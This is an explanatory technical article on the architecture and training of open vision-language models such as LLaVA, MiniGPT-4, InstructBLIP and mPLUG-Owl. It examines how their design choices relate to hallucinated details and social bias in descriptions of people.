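# How open vision-language models describe people: LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and their successors

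## What these models are and what counts as an unsupported claim about a person

A vision-language model is a program that takes a picture and some text, usually a question or request, and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and describe images for readers who cannot see them. The models discussed here all contain a language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one word at a time. In 2023 several research groups extended freely downloadable language models to take pictures as input. The best-known results were LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, and much of what researchers know about how open models describe people comes from tests of these four.

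The tests concern two faults. A model may describe people differently according to their apparent gender, race, age or body, and it may make statements about them that the picture does not support. The way either fault can arise depends on how the model turns a picture into text.

### From a picture to a sentence

A user might give a model a picture of a person in scrubs in a hospital corridor and ask it to describe the image. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) uses an example of this kind because the person could realistically be either a doctor or a nurse.

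The image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), runs first. LLaVA's encoder, ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which is what the 14 in its name refers to. A picture 224 pixels on a side yields 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all. The encoder makes one vector for each patch, and its layers mix information between the vectors, so the vector for a patch of blue sleeve also carries some information about the arm, the corridor and the face.

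The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into inputs for the language model. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of fixed length. The connector must produce vectors of the same length. In LLaVA, as Liu, Li and colleagues explain in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix $W$, which multiplies the encoder's vectors $Z$ to give the converted vectors $H = WZ$. These are called image tokens, and they are placed next to the tokens of the request in the language model's input.

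The language model backbone, a text model called Vicuna in LLaVA's case, then writes the answer. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the program picks one, and that token joins the input for the next step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. In a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' notation, with $v$ for the picture, $q$ for the request and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ for the tokens of the answer:

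$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on both the picture and the words already written. If the answer so far is "The nurse is holding", the next token depends partly on the image tokens and partly on what nurses hold in the backbone's training text. "A clipboard" is a likely continuation even if the picture doesn't contain one. An early guess about who the person is can therefore shape the rest of the description.

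The way the program picks a token also affects what researchers measure. Suppose that after "This person is a" the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.51 and "doctor" 0.49 for a picture of a woman, and the reverse for a man. A program that always takes the likelier token will call the woman a nurse and the man a doctor every time, while one that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will call each of them a nurse about half the time. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked each model each question three times for every picture and averaged over the answers.

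### How the parts learn

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides the training into three steps. Developers pretrain the image encoder and the language model separately, align the two on captioned pictures, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions.

The encoder in many of these models comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. CLIP's training is contrastive. It runs on batches of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and the training adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other $N-1$. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, the penalty for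 picture $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how heavily the closest wrong captions weigh. A second penalty of the same form runs from captions to pictures. Nobody labels the pictures by hand. The encoder becomes sensitive to whatever in a picture helps to pick out the right caption, and if web captions say "nurse" more often beside women in scrubs than beside men in scrubs, then a feminine appearance is one of the things that helps. Starting from a ready-made encoder remains the usual practice, according to Xu (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, though some recent developers train the encoder from scratch together with the language model or leave it out.

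During alignment, developers train the model to produce a picture's caption from its image tokens. They then do instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests about pictures paired with good answers, so that it can answer questions as well as write captions. Both steps raise the probability of the example caption or answer under the product formula above, but the formula includes no check of that text against the picture.

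Developers call a part frozen when they leave it unchanged while other parts learn. Liu and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model during alignment and trained only the connector. They then kept the encoder frozen while tuning the connector and the language model on instructions. Freezing saves computation and makes faults easier to trace, since a frozen encoder gives exactly the same vectors before and after instruction tuning.

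### False claims and unsettled claims

Suppose the picture of the person in scrubs contains no clipboard, but the model writes, "She holds a clipboard. She is a caring nurse from a poor family."

The claim about the clipboard is false, as anyone can see by looking at the picture. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning that the model names an object or detail that is not in the picture. Li and colleagues define object hallucination as a description with objects that are inconsistent with the picture or absent from it. They add that a finer definition could also include attributes. Including them matters for descriptions of people, because a model can name every object correctly and still get the person's hair or expression wrong.

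The second sentence has a different defect. Nothing visible shows whether the woman is caring, how much money her family had, or which of two hospital jobs she does. The picture leaves these claims unsettled even if they happen to be true. "Unsupported claim" covers both defects, but they need different tests. Comparing the objects in a description with those in the picture will catch the clipboard but not the claim that her family was poor.

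Whether a claim is supported is a matter of degree. Scrubs and a corridor are good grounds for saying that the person works in a hospital, though an actor might wear the same clothes on a film set. They are poor grounds for choosing between doctor and nurse. A badge with a job title would settle the question if the encoder preserved that detail. *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) tested open-weight encoders on small details in high-resolution pictures, and every one scored within 10 points of chance when given the full image. Those encoders had to match a whole picture with a label, whereas a vision-language model usually gets many vectors for each picture and may keep more detail. Even so, a model can make an unfounded guess about a job title that a person could read off the badge.

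Whether an invented detail is an error also depends on the request. A user who asks for a story is asking the model to make things up, so a poor childhood in the story is not an error. But the model may still write poor childhoods more often for people of one group than for others. Fraser and Kiritchenko included requests for stories and character backstories in their tests to look for such differences.

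### Social bias and perceived groups

*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) defines social bias as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. Because unfairness is hard to measure, tests of model output use a narrower definition, which is a systematic difference in output that corresponds to the apparent social group of the person shown. Deciding whether a given difference is unfair requires a separate argument.

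Lee and colleagues also distinguish bias in a network's internal vectors from bias in the model's output. Researchers have often found that internal bias does not carry through to the output, so a biased image encoder is a reason to test the model's descriptions but does not establish that they are biased.

Social bias and unsupported claims can occur separately or together. A model that mentions a nonexistent clipboard when describing every hospital worker hallucinates without social bias. A model that mentions women's hair and men's equipment may write nothing untrue and still treat the two groups differently. A model that calls only the women caring nurses, with nothing in the pictures to support it, makes an unsupported claim that is also biased.

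The groups in these tests are perceived ones. Perceived gender and race are the categories a viewer would assign from appearance, and may not match the person's own identity. Fraser and Kiritchenko limit their study to masculine and feminine physical characteristics and perceived skin colour, and leave aside gender identity and nonbinary expression. Even the word "she" in the description above is based on appearance. Lee and colleagues point out that annotators' bias unavoidably enters the labels unless the people in a dataset state their own gender.

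Race is even harder to categorize. According to Lee and colleagues, some image studies use two categories, Black and white, and others use as many as seven. Other studies record skin tone, often on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which was first used to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light. That scale works less well for darker skin. The newer Monk scale has ten tones that cover dark and light skin evenly. But skin tone is different from race, so a gap between light and dark skin in one study is not necessarily the same as a gap between Black and white people in another.

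### Two acceptable answers to an ambiguous picture

Researchers often use matched images, also called counterfactual images, to test whether a person's apparent group alone changes a model's answer. These images are made to differ only in the person's apparent group. Researchers may then ask a forced-choice question, which offers fixed answers, such as "Is this person a doctor or a nurse?" To judge the model's reply, they need some idea of what a good reply would be.

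Fraser and Kiritchenko set out two acceptable responses, adapted from work on text-to-image models. The first, "ambiguity-in, ambiguity-out", applies when the picture holds too little information to answer the question, and the model should answer that this is so. In scoring, they also accept random choices between the labels, which on average favour no group. The second, "ambiguity-in, consistency-out", applies when a cue in the picture makes one answer more probable, such as an expensive necklace or a business suit when the question is whether a person has high or low status. The model may then choose, but the distribution of its answers should be the same for a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in the same scene.

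A serious objection to requiring consistency is that it makes a model less accurate, because most nurses in the United States are women and most doctors are men, so apparent gender is evidence about a person's job. Lee and colleagues record a similar objection to demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. The objection is that this rule excludes the most accurate predictor when the true outcome correlates with group membership.

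In a hypothetical hospital, 260 of the 300 nurses and 40 of the 100 doctors are women. A model that calls every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is right 320 times out of 400, while a model that calls everyone a nurse is right 300 times. The stereotype raises accuracy by five percentage points, but it gets every female doctor wrong and every male doctor right. People already make this mistake about women doctors, which is why Fraser and Kiritchenko chose to look for it in models. The model that always says "nurse" is consistent, but it misdescribes all 100 doctors. A model can avoid false statements altogether only by replying that the picture does not show which job the person has. A consistent model therefore passes a test of equal treatment, but its claims about any one person may be just as unsupported.

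The appeal to accuracy is even weaker when the matched images are computer-generated, because the person pictured does not exist and so has no actual job.

### Open weights, and the models in use in late 2026

All this testing is easier when researchers have the model itself. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines a model as open-weight when its developers release the trained weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download and run. An open-source release also includes the training data and code. With the weights alone, a researcher can read the probabilities of "doctor" and "nurse" and detect a bias toward one word that never shows in the written answer. Researchers can also swap one image encoder for another, train a new connector and compare the results, or retrain the model on different examples. In *OpenEmbed*, for instance, Xie (2026) retrained Qwen3.5, a family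 of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to turn pictures and text into vectors for search.

Alibaba's Qwen models lead open vision-language models in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, up to 23 May 2026. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, had 206.8 million, more than any other model in the report's lists, including text-only models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 64.6 million. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) and Google's Gemma 3 (12B), which also takes images, had between 17 and 18 million each. Among newer releases, Google's Gemma 4 31B had 9.88 million and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had 5.31 million on Hugging Face's counters in the second half of 2026. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video, in early December (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B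 with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

Downloads are a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download. None of the four models from 2023 appears in their top-ten lists. This fits the general picture that the field has moved on to newer models, but it is weak evidence by itself because Lambert and Brand track only a selected set of about 1,500 models.

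Researchers still use the 2023 models partly because early studies used them. Fraser and Kiritchenko chose their four mainly because these were available at the time, when they had no access to the commercial alternatives, and later researchers who want to compare their results with the early ones have to run the same models. LLaVA is also useful because Liu and colleagues released its instruction data and code along with the weights, so a researcher can search the training examples for a phrase that the model keeps producing. Recent developers seldom allow this. Of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the full data recipe. A researcher can measure what Qwen3-VL writes about the woman in scrubs, but tracing the words back to training examples is much harder.

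## How LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl were built

Four research groups published these models in April and May 2023. LLaVA came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Columbia University, MiniGPT-4 from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, InstructBLIP mainly from Salesforce Research, and mPLUG-Owl from Alibaba. Each group connected an existing image encoder to an existing language model, and most of the new work went into the connector and the training. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use a connector from BLIP-2, a model Salesforce released in January 2023.

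### Encoders, backbones and the size of the picture

LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl start from the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million parameters (trained numbers). MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use the EVA-CLIP project's ViT-g/14, which has about a billion. Both encoders use 14-pixel patches, so each divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 patches. That is the standard input size for ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 uses it for both encoders.

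Encoders of this type also compute one vector that summarizes the whole picture, so Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, count 257 vectors for ViT-L/14, each with 1,024 numbers.

The program has to shrink the picture before the encoder runs, which removes some detail. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of about 18. A face that was 500 pixels wide becomes 28 pixels wide and covers about four patches. A name badge that was 100 pixels wide shrinks to less than 6, and no connector can recover its letters.

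LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 write their answers with Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned on conversations. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the plain 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for *mPLUG-Owl*, to show that their training method did not depend on a language model already tuned to follow instructions. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) built four versions of *InstructBLIP*, two with Vicuna (7 and 13 billion parameters) and two with Google's FlanT5 (3 and 11 billion). A test result for "InstructBLIP" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the researchers ran.

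The developers expected their models to inherit faults from these ready-made parts. Liu and colleagues warn that LLaVA can inherit bias from both CLIP and Vicuna. Dai and colleagues advise against using InstructBLIP in any application without first assessing its safety and fairness for that application.

### LLaVA's projection keeps every patch

LLaVA's connector is a matrix $W$ that turns the encoder's vector $z_i$ for each patch $i$ into one image token, $h_i = W z_i$.

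The encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers, and the input vectors of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna have 4,096. *OnceSelect* (2026) gives these widths for a later version, LLaVA-1.5, and they are the same in the original. So $W$ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million trained parameters, a tiny part of the model.

The projection doesn't merge patches or leave any out, so 256 image tokens reach the language model. It need not lose anything within a patch either. Each output vector is longer than its input, so the columns of $W$ can be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. If they are, one can recover the encoder's vector exactly from the image token:

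$$z_i = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top h_i$$

However, a detail can survive the projection without affecting the answer. $W$ may shrink the difference between two vectors so much that the language model treats them alike, or the model may never have learned to use that difference.

Liu and colleagues chose such a simple connector because it let them try different training data quickly. They also compared vectors from two of the encoder's layers. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the model answered 90.92% correctly with vectors from the second-last layer and 89.96% with vectors from the last. They suggest that the last layer mostly represents the picture as a whole, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. If so, the choice could matter for descriptions of clothing, though ScienceQA does not test that. BLIP-2 also takes its vectors from the second-last layer.

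LLaVA had every patch of a picture available but sometimes combined their contents wrongly. One test picture showed a fridge containing yogurt and strawberries, and the model answered yes when asked whether there was strawberry-flavored yogurt. Liu and colleagues describe this as treating the picture as a "bag of patches". In a picture of two people, the same kind of error could lead the model to describe one person as wearing the other's uniform.

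### The Q-Former reduces the picture to 32 vectors

BLIP-2's connector, the Querying Transformer or Q-Former, sends the language model a short summary of the picture instead of the patches. It is a small network with 188 million parameters, about 45 times as many as LLaVA's matrix. It contains 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, called queries. Training sets their starting values, which are the same for every picture.

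The queries change as they pass through the network's layers. In some layers, called self-attention layers, they exchange information with one another. In cross-attention layers they take in information from the encoder's vectors. Let $q_j$ be one query and $z_1, \dots, z_{257}$ the encoder's vectors. The layer first computes how much weight the query gives to each of those vectors:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left((Aq_j)^\top (Bz_i)/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{257} \exp\left((Aq_j)^\top (Bz_k)/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

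The weights for each query add up to 1. The layer then adds a weighted average of the encoder's vectors to the query:

$$q_j' = q_j + \sum_{i=1}^{257} \alpha_{ji}\, C z_i$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are trained matrices, and $d$ is the number of entries in each of the vectors $Aq_j$ and $Bz_i$. Suppose that, for the picture of the person in scrubs, one query gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of sleeve, 0.3 to a patch of trousers and 0.1 to everything else. The query then receives mostly a blend of information from the sleeve and trousers. The network computes several such averages in parallel in each cross-attention layer. These layers occur in every second block, so the weights a query gives to patches in a later block can depend on the information it received in an earlier one.

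After the last block, 32 output vectors $e_1, \dots, e_{32}$ remain. A final matrix $P$ converts each to the length that the language model needs, $h_j = P e_j$, and the results are the image tokens. The language model gets 32 of them, one for every eight patches, while LLaVA's gets 256. Before the final conversion, the Q-Former's output contains $32 \times 768 = 24{,}576$ numbers, less than a tenth of the $257 \times 1{,}024 = 263{,}168$ in the ViT-L/14 encoder's output. The Q-Former's output stays at 32 vectors even if the picture has a higher resolution.

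What the 32 vectors keep depends on how Li, Li and colleagues trained them. They began without a language model. The Q-Former has a second half that processes text, and they trained both halves together on pictures with captions, using three objectives at once. The contrastive objective resembles CLIP's. It compares a vector $t$ for the caption with each of the query outputs and takes the best match as the similarity of picture and caption:

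$$s = \max_{j} \; \mathrm{sim}(e_j, t)$$

The matching objective trains the network to tell whether a caption belongs to a picture, using wrong captions that are hard to rule out. The generation objective trains it to produce the caption word by word. The text half cannot directly access the encoder's vectors, so anything it needs for the caption must come through the queries.

The developers then attached a frozen language model and trained the Q-Former again, this time so that the language model would produce the right caption from the image tokens. When they skipped the earlier training without the language model, scores on questions about pictures were much lower with both kinds of language model they tried.

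All of these objectives train the queries to keep information that helps with captions. Li, Li and colleagues describe the Q-Former as an "information bottleneck" that passes on the most useful information and removes what is irrelevant. Here "useful" means useful for predicting captions like those in the training data. An earlier Salesforce model wrote ten captions for each web picture, a CLIP model ranked them together with the original caption, and the developers kept the top two. CLIP therefore had some influence on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP too, although neither uses a CLIP encoder from OpenAI.

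### MiniGPT-4 reuses the Q-Former, and InstructBLIP gives it the question

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connected BLIP-2's encoder and trained Q-Former, both unchanged, to Vicuna through one new linear layer. The Q-Former had been trained to work with other language models, OPT and FlanT5, so the new layer had to convert its output into a form Vicuna could use.

In MiniGPT-4 the picture always produces the same 32 image tokens, whatever the user asks. InstructBLIP's developers changed this by feeding the user's instruction into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The instruction's tokens join the queries in the self-attention layers, which changes the queries and therefore the weights $\alpha_{ji}$ that they give to the patches. *Hyperbolic Learning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) writes the original Q-Former as a function of the encoder's output $v$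 and the queries $Q$. In that notation, with $x$ for the instruction, the two designs are

$$E = M_{\mathrm{QF}}(v, Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad E = M_{\mathrm{QF}}(v, Q, x)$$

BLIP-2's developers had already given the Q-Former the question when they fine-tuned their model to answer questions. Dai and colleagues made this part of general instruction tuning and trained versions without it for comparison. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, removing the instruction from the Q-Former lowered the score on ScienceQA from 60.5 to 55.2 and on iVQA, a set of questions about videos, from 52.2 to 36.8. On GQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, the score fell only from 49.2 to 48.2. The benefit varies a lot with the kind of question, and none of these tests is mainly about people's appearance.

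The design affects tests of social bias. If a researcher asks InstructBLIP to describe the person in scrubs and then asks whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, the language model gets different image tokens the second time. The question about jobs may direct the queries to a stethoscope, but also to the person's face or hair if those helped to predict jobs in training. An unbiased description would therefore be weak evidence that the model will answer the forced-choice question without bias. This is an inference from the design, and a researcher could check it by comparing the attention weights for the two requests.

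### mPLUG-Owl also condenses the picture, but trains the encoder

Ye and colleagues call their connector a visual abstractor. Like the Q-Former, it condenses the encoder's output into a small set of learned vectors. They describe the set as "several learnable tokens". If $f_V$ is the encoder, $f_K$ the abstractor and $f_L$ the language model, then the answer to a request $x$ about a picture $I$ is

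$$\text{answer} = f_L\big(f_K(f_V(I)),\, x\big)$$

They say they condense the patch vectors because a long list makes the language model slower and more expensive to run and, in their view, breaks up the fine detail of the picture. LLaVA's developers instead passed every patch to the language model.

mPLUG-Owl differs most from the other three in the training of its encoder. The other groups kept theirs frozen throughout. Ye and colleagues argue that a frozen encoder with a small connector leaves too few trainable parameters to align pictures with language properly. They started from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and continued to train it, together with the abstractor, on captioned pictures.

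A trained encoder can learn distinctions that CLIP missed, and can also learn more associations between appearance and words from the new captions. Researchers can test LLaVA's encoder by testing the original CLIP, but to test mPLUG-Owl's they would have to extract the changed encoder.

Ye and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training the encoder. They compared the full model with versions that skipped the caption stage or parts of the instruction data, using 82 questions about 50 pictures and grading the answers by hand. Without the caption stage, the share of questions on which the model showed "visual understanding" fell from 95.2% to 47.6%. But that stage trains the abstractor as well as the encoder. Testing a version with a frozen encoder and a trained abstractor would have separated the two effects.

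The grading standard also allowed some unsupported claims. An answer counted as showing visual understanding if it faithfully reflected more than 60% of the information in the picture. A description that correctly mentioned the scrubs, corridor and trolley could meet that standard and still say the person had a clipboard when there wasn't one.

### What a narrow connector could lose about a person

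One hypothesis is that connectors with few output vectors drop details of faces and clothing, and that the language model then fills the gaps with whatever usually appears in similar text. Training a Q-Former on captions such as "a nurse in a hospital corridor" does little to make it preserve the shape of a collar, the texture of someone's hair or a slight frown. Apparent gender would probably get through, because captions often say "man" or "woman". The language model might then receive the information that a person in scrubs looks like a woman but not the small cues that could show her job, which would make stereotyped guesses more likely.

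A narrow connector might also drop some of the cues to a person's race or age, which would have the opposite effect of making the model's answers vary less between groups. The number of vectors does not determine which effect is stronger.

Some evidence supports the first part of the hypothesis, that connectors lose important detail. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared which pictures had the most similar vectors before and after the connector in several models, and found that 40 to 60% of these nearest neighbors changed. It also tried to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. Captioning was worse when patches were reconstructed poorly, and poor reconstruction helped explain wrong answers to questions about fine detail. These results concern connectors in general and do not show that fewer image tokens make descriptions of people worse.

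An experiment with MiniGPT-4 bears more directly on width. Zhu and colleagues removed the Q-Former and connected the encoder's output straight to Vicuna through a linear layer, much as in LLaVA. Removing a very harmful bottleneck should have clearly raised the scores, but accuracy changed only slightly, falling from 58.2% to 56.9% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that call for general knowledge, and rising from 32.2% to 33.4% on GQA. They concluded that the Q-Former was not critical to the model's more advanced skills.

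This is evidence against a large general loss, but only weak evidence against a loss of detail about people, because many of the questions in these sets can be answered without knowing what is on someone's collar. The version without a Q-Former also lost everything the Q-Former had learned in BLIP-2's training, which could have hidden a gain from the extra image tokens.

Individual examples give mixed evidence. Dai and colleagues show how three of the models described Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, whose sitter wears a brownish-yellow jacket and a headscarf that covers her hair. InstructBLIP described a blue dress and hair pulled back into a bun, and MiniGPT-4 described a blue dress and a white apron. LLaVA mentioned the headscarf but added a large blue hat and suggested the painting was in the style of Rembrandt. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which both have a Q-Former, mentioned the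 earring, and LLaVA did not. However, the earring is in the painting's title, so a language model can supply it once the painting is recognized. The hypothesis predicts the mistakes about clothing, but one famous painting is very little evidence, and LLaVA made mistakes as well.

Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA named Elon Musk in a portrait and in a joke picture of him dressed as a dog, although he appears nowhere in the data from either stage of LLaVA's own training. The frozen CLIP encoder and the linear projection must have preserved enough of his face to identify him. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, mPLUG-Owl named four of the five film characters in a picture, while MiniGPT-4 failed to name them. Since mPLUG-Owl, like MiniGPT-4, condenses the picture into a small set of vectors, such a set can carry enough detail to identify well-known characters, at least in some pictures.

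### What each group trained, and on how much data

All four groups trained first on captions and then on instructions, but they used very different amounts of data. Liu and colleagues used 595,000 captioned pictures from CC3M, a set of about three million. To keep common subjects from crowding out the rest, they dropped noun phrases that occurred fewer than three times and kept at most 100 randomly chosen captions for each phrase that occurred more than 100 times. They trained only $W$, in a single pass through the selected pictures, which took four hours on eight processors.

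Liu and colleagues used 158,000 examples based on about 80,000 pictures for the instruction stage: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the examples without access to the pictures. Liu and colleagues trained both $W$ and the whole of Vicuna on three passes through the examples, so the language model's habits of wording could change at this stage.

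Vicuna stayed frozen at both stages in MiniGPT-4. Zhu and colleagues first trained the linear layer for 20,000 steps of 256 image-caption pairs each, about 5 million pairs in all. The model often repeated itself or broke off mid-sentence. They then trained the same layer on 3,500 detailed descriptions that the model had drafted and that ChatGPT and the developers had corrected. This took about seven minutes on one processor. In a sample of 100 images, the share of failed descriptions fell from 35% to 2%.

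Such a small second stage can hardly have taught the model much about the visual world. It mostly changed how the model writes. MiniGPT-4's knowledge of what nurses carry or how they behave comes from its language model, which neither stage altered. The encoder, the Q-Former and the linear layer link a given face to a given word.

The figure of 5 million pairs also understates the data used to train MiniGPT-4. Zhu and colleagues' score comparison lists 129 million pairs for BLIP-2 and 5 million for MiniGPT-4. But MiniGPT-4's Q-Former was already trained as part of BLIP-2, so it retains whatever associations it learned from those 129 million pairs.

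InstructBLIP starts from the same BLIP-2 training on 129 million pictures. BLIP-2 had no version with Vicuna, so Dai and colleagues repeated the training with Vicuna. They then tuned only the Q-Former on a mixture of 13 datasets and kept the encoder and language model frozen. The largest dataset has 14 million web pictures with captions, and the next largest has 800,000 questions about text on book covers. Several of the datasets have answers of a word or two, and one is the instruction data that Liu and colleagues made for LLaVA.

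With sizes so unequal, sampling examples at random would nearly always pick a web caption. Dai and colleagues therefore drew from dataset $d$, which has $S_d$ examples, with probability

$$p_d = \frac{\sqrt{S_d}}{\sum_i \sqrt{S_i}}$$

and then adjusted a few of the weights by hand. The web captions outnumber the 150,000 LLaVA examples by 93 to 1, but under this formula the model trains on them only about 10 times as often. Training ran for at most 60,000 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter version, with 128 examples per step, that is up to 7.7 million examples, many more than LLaVA's 158,000 repeated three times.

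For datasets about text in pictures, Dai and colleagues also ran separate text-recognition software and added its output to the instruction. A good score on such a dataset therefore does not show that InstructBLIP could read a name badge unaided.

mPLUG-Owl's caption stage was the largest that any of the four groups ran themselves for a single model. Ye and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps with 4,096 pairs in each, or about 205 million pairs. The captions came mainly from two very large web collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. LLaVA's caption stage was more than 300 times smaller.

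In the instruction stage they froze the encoder and adapted the language model with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In place of changing a large matrix $M$ in the language model, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices and trains only those:

$$M' = M + UV$$

If $M$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $U$ has eight columns and $V$ has eight rows, together they contain only about 65,000, and only these are trained. The language model can still change, but only in a limited number of ways. The abstract and introduction of *mPLUG-Owl* list the abstractor among the parts trained at this stage, but its description of the method has everything frozen except LoRA.

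mPLUG-Owl's instruction data combined 242,000 text-only examples from three existing collections with 150,000 examples with pictures from LLaVA's data. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl were therefore all trained on largely the same GPT-4-written texts about pictures, though in very different proportions. If those texts repeatedly use certain wording to describe men and women, the same wording could appear in all three models' output, and agreement between the models would not be independent evidence of where it came from.

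### The four designs compared

The table lists each model's main design choices. LLaVA's image size is the standard one for its encoder, and MiniGPT-4's comes from BLIP-2.

| | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14, trained further |
| Picture size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 |
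| Connector | One matrix | BLIP-2's Q-Former and a new linear layer | Q-Former that also takes in the instruction, and a linear layer | Visual abstractor |
| Image tokens | 256 | 32 | 32 | "Several" |
| Language model backbone | Vicuna | Vicuna | Vicuna (7B, 13B) or FlanT5 (3B, 11B) | LLaMA (7B) |
| Trained on captions | Matrix | Linear layer; Q-Former earlier, in BLIP-2 | Q-Former and linear layer, as in BLIP-2 | Encoder and abstractor |
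| Caption data | 595,000 pairs | About 5 million pairs, after BLIP-2's 129 million pictures | 129 million pictures | About 205 million pairs |
| Trained on instructions | Matrix and language model | Linear layer | Q-Former | Language model through LoRA, possibly also abstractor |
| Instruction data | 158,000 examples | 3,500 descriptions | 13 datasets with about 15 million examples, mostly web captions | 242,000 text-only examples and 150,000 with pictures |

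No two models in the table differ in only one row. Fraser and Kiritchenko, who compared these four models, point out that each had its own training method and datasets. If a test found that LLaVA describes women as nurses more often than InstructBLIP does, the cause could be the encoder, the number of image tokens, the instruction's path into the Q-Former, the tuning of the language model, the training examples, or a combination of these. Four models provide too few results to tell these explanations apart.

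The same problem affects explanations of why models invent details. Li, Du and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP invents fewer objects than the others because much of its instruction data is short. That is plausible, but InstructBLIP also uses a different connector from LLaVA and keeps its language model frozen. MiniGPT-4 is a closer match for the Vicuna versions of InstructBLIP because it has the same image encoder, a Q-Former from the same source and a language model from the same family, but the two still differ in their Q-Former inputs and later training data.

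Comparisons within one project can be more informative, because the developers can change one part and repeat the same training. Li, Li and colleagues did this for BLIP-2 on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. Replacing the image encoder ViT-L/14 with ViT-g/14 raised accuracy from 49.7% to 52.3% when the language model was OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 62.3% to 63.0% when it was the smaller FlanT5. Keeping ViT-g/14 and replacing that OPT model with FlanT5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 63.0%. For general questions, the choice between these two language models mattered more than the choice between these two encoders. VQAv2 scores do not measure whether a model treats a man and a woman in the same scrubs alike, and the encoder could matter more there.

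## How later open models changed the design

LLaVA did better than InstructBLIP in open-ended conversation about pictures but worse on questions with one-word answers. To find out why, LLaVA's developers added changes to their model one at a time, testing it after each. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the resulting model, LLaVA-1.5. In 2026, *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues) still used LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP as representative open models.

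### Short answers and a second connector layer

Each row of the table includes all the changes from the rows above it. MME tests perception with yes-or-no questions. The language model has 7 billion parameters in every row.

| Change | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 809.6 | not tested |
| Questions from VQAv2 | 1197.0 | 47.0 |
| Instruction on the form of the answer | 1323.8 | 46.8 |
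| Two-layer connector | 1355.2 | 47.3 |
| Questions on general knowledge and on text in pictures | 1377.6 | 50.0 |
| Questions about regions of a picture | 1426.5 | 50.3 |
| 336-pixel encoder | 1450 | 51.4 |
| Training questions from GQA | 1469.2 | 62.0 |
| Text-only conversations | 1510.7 | 62.0 |

The first two changes account for 514 of the 701 points gained on MME. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer "no". The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions because its training data lacked them, and a model that does this scores badly however much detail its encoder preserves. This tendency also matters in tests about people, so if LLaVA answers "yes" to "Is this person a nurse?", a researcher should check that it doesn't also answer "yes" to "Is this person a doctor?"

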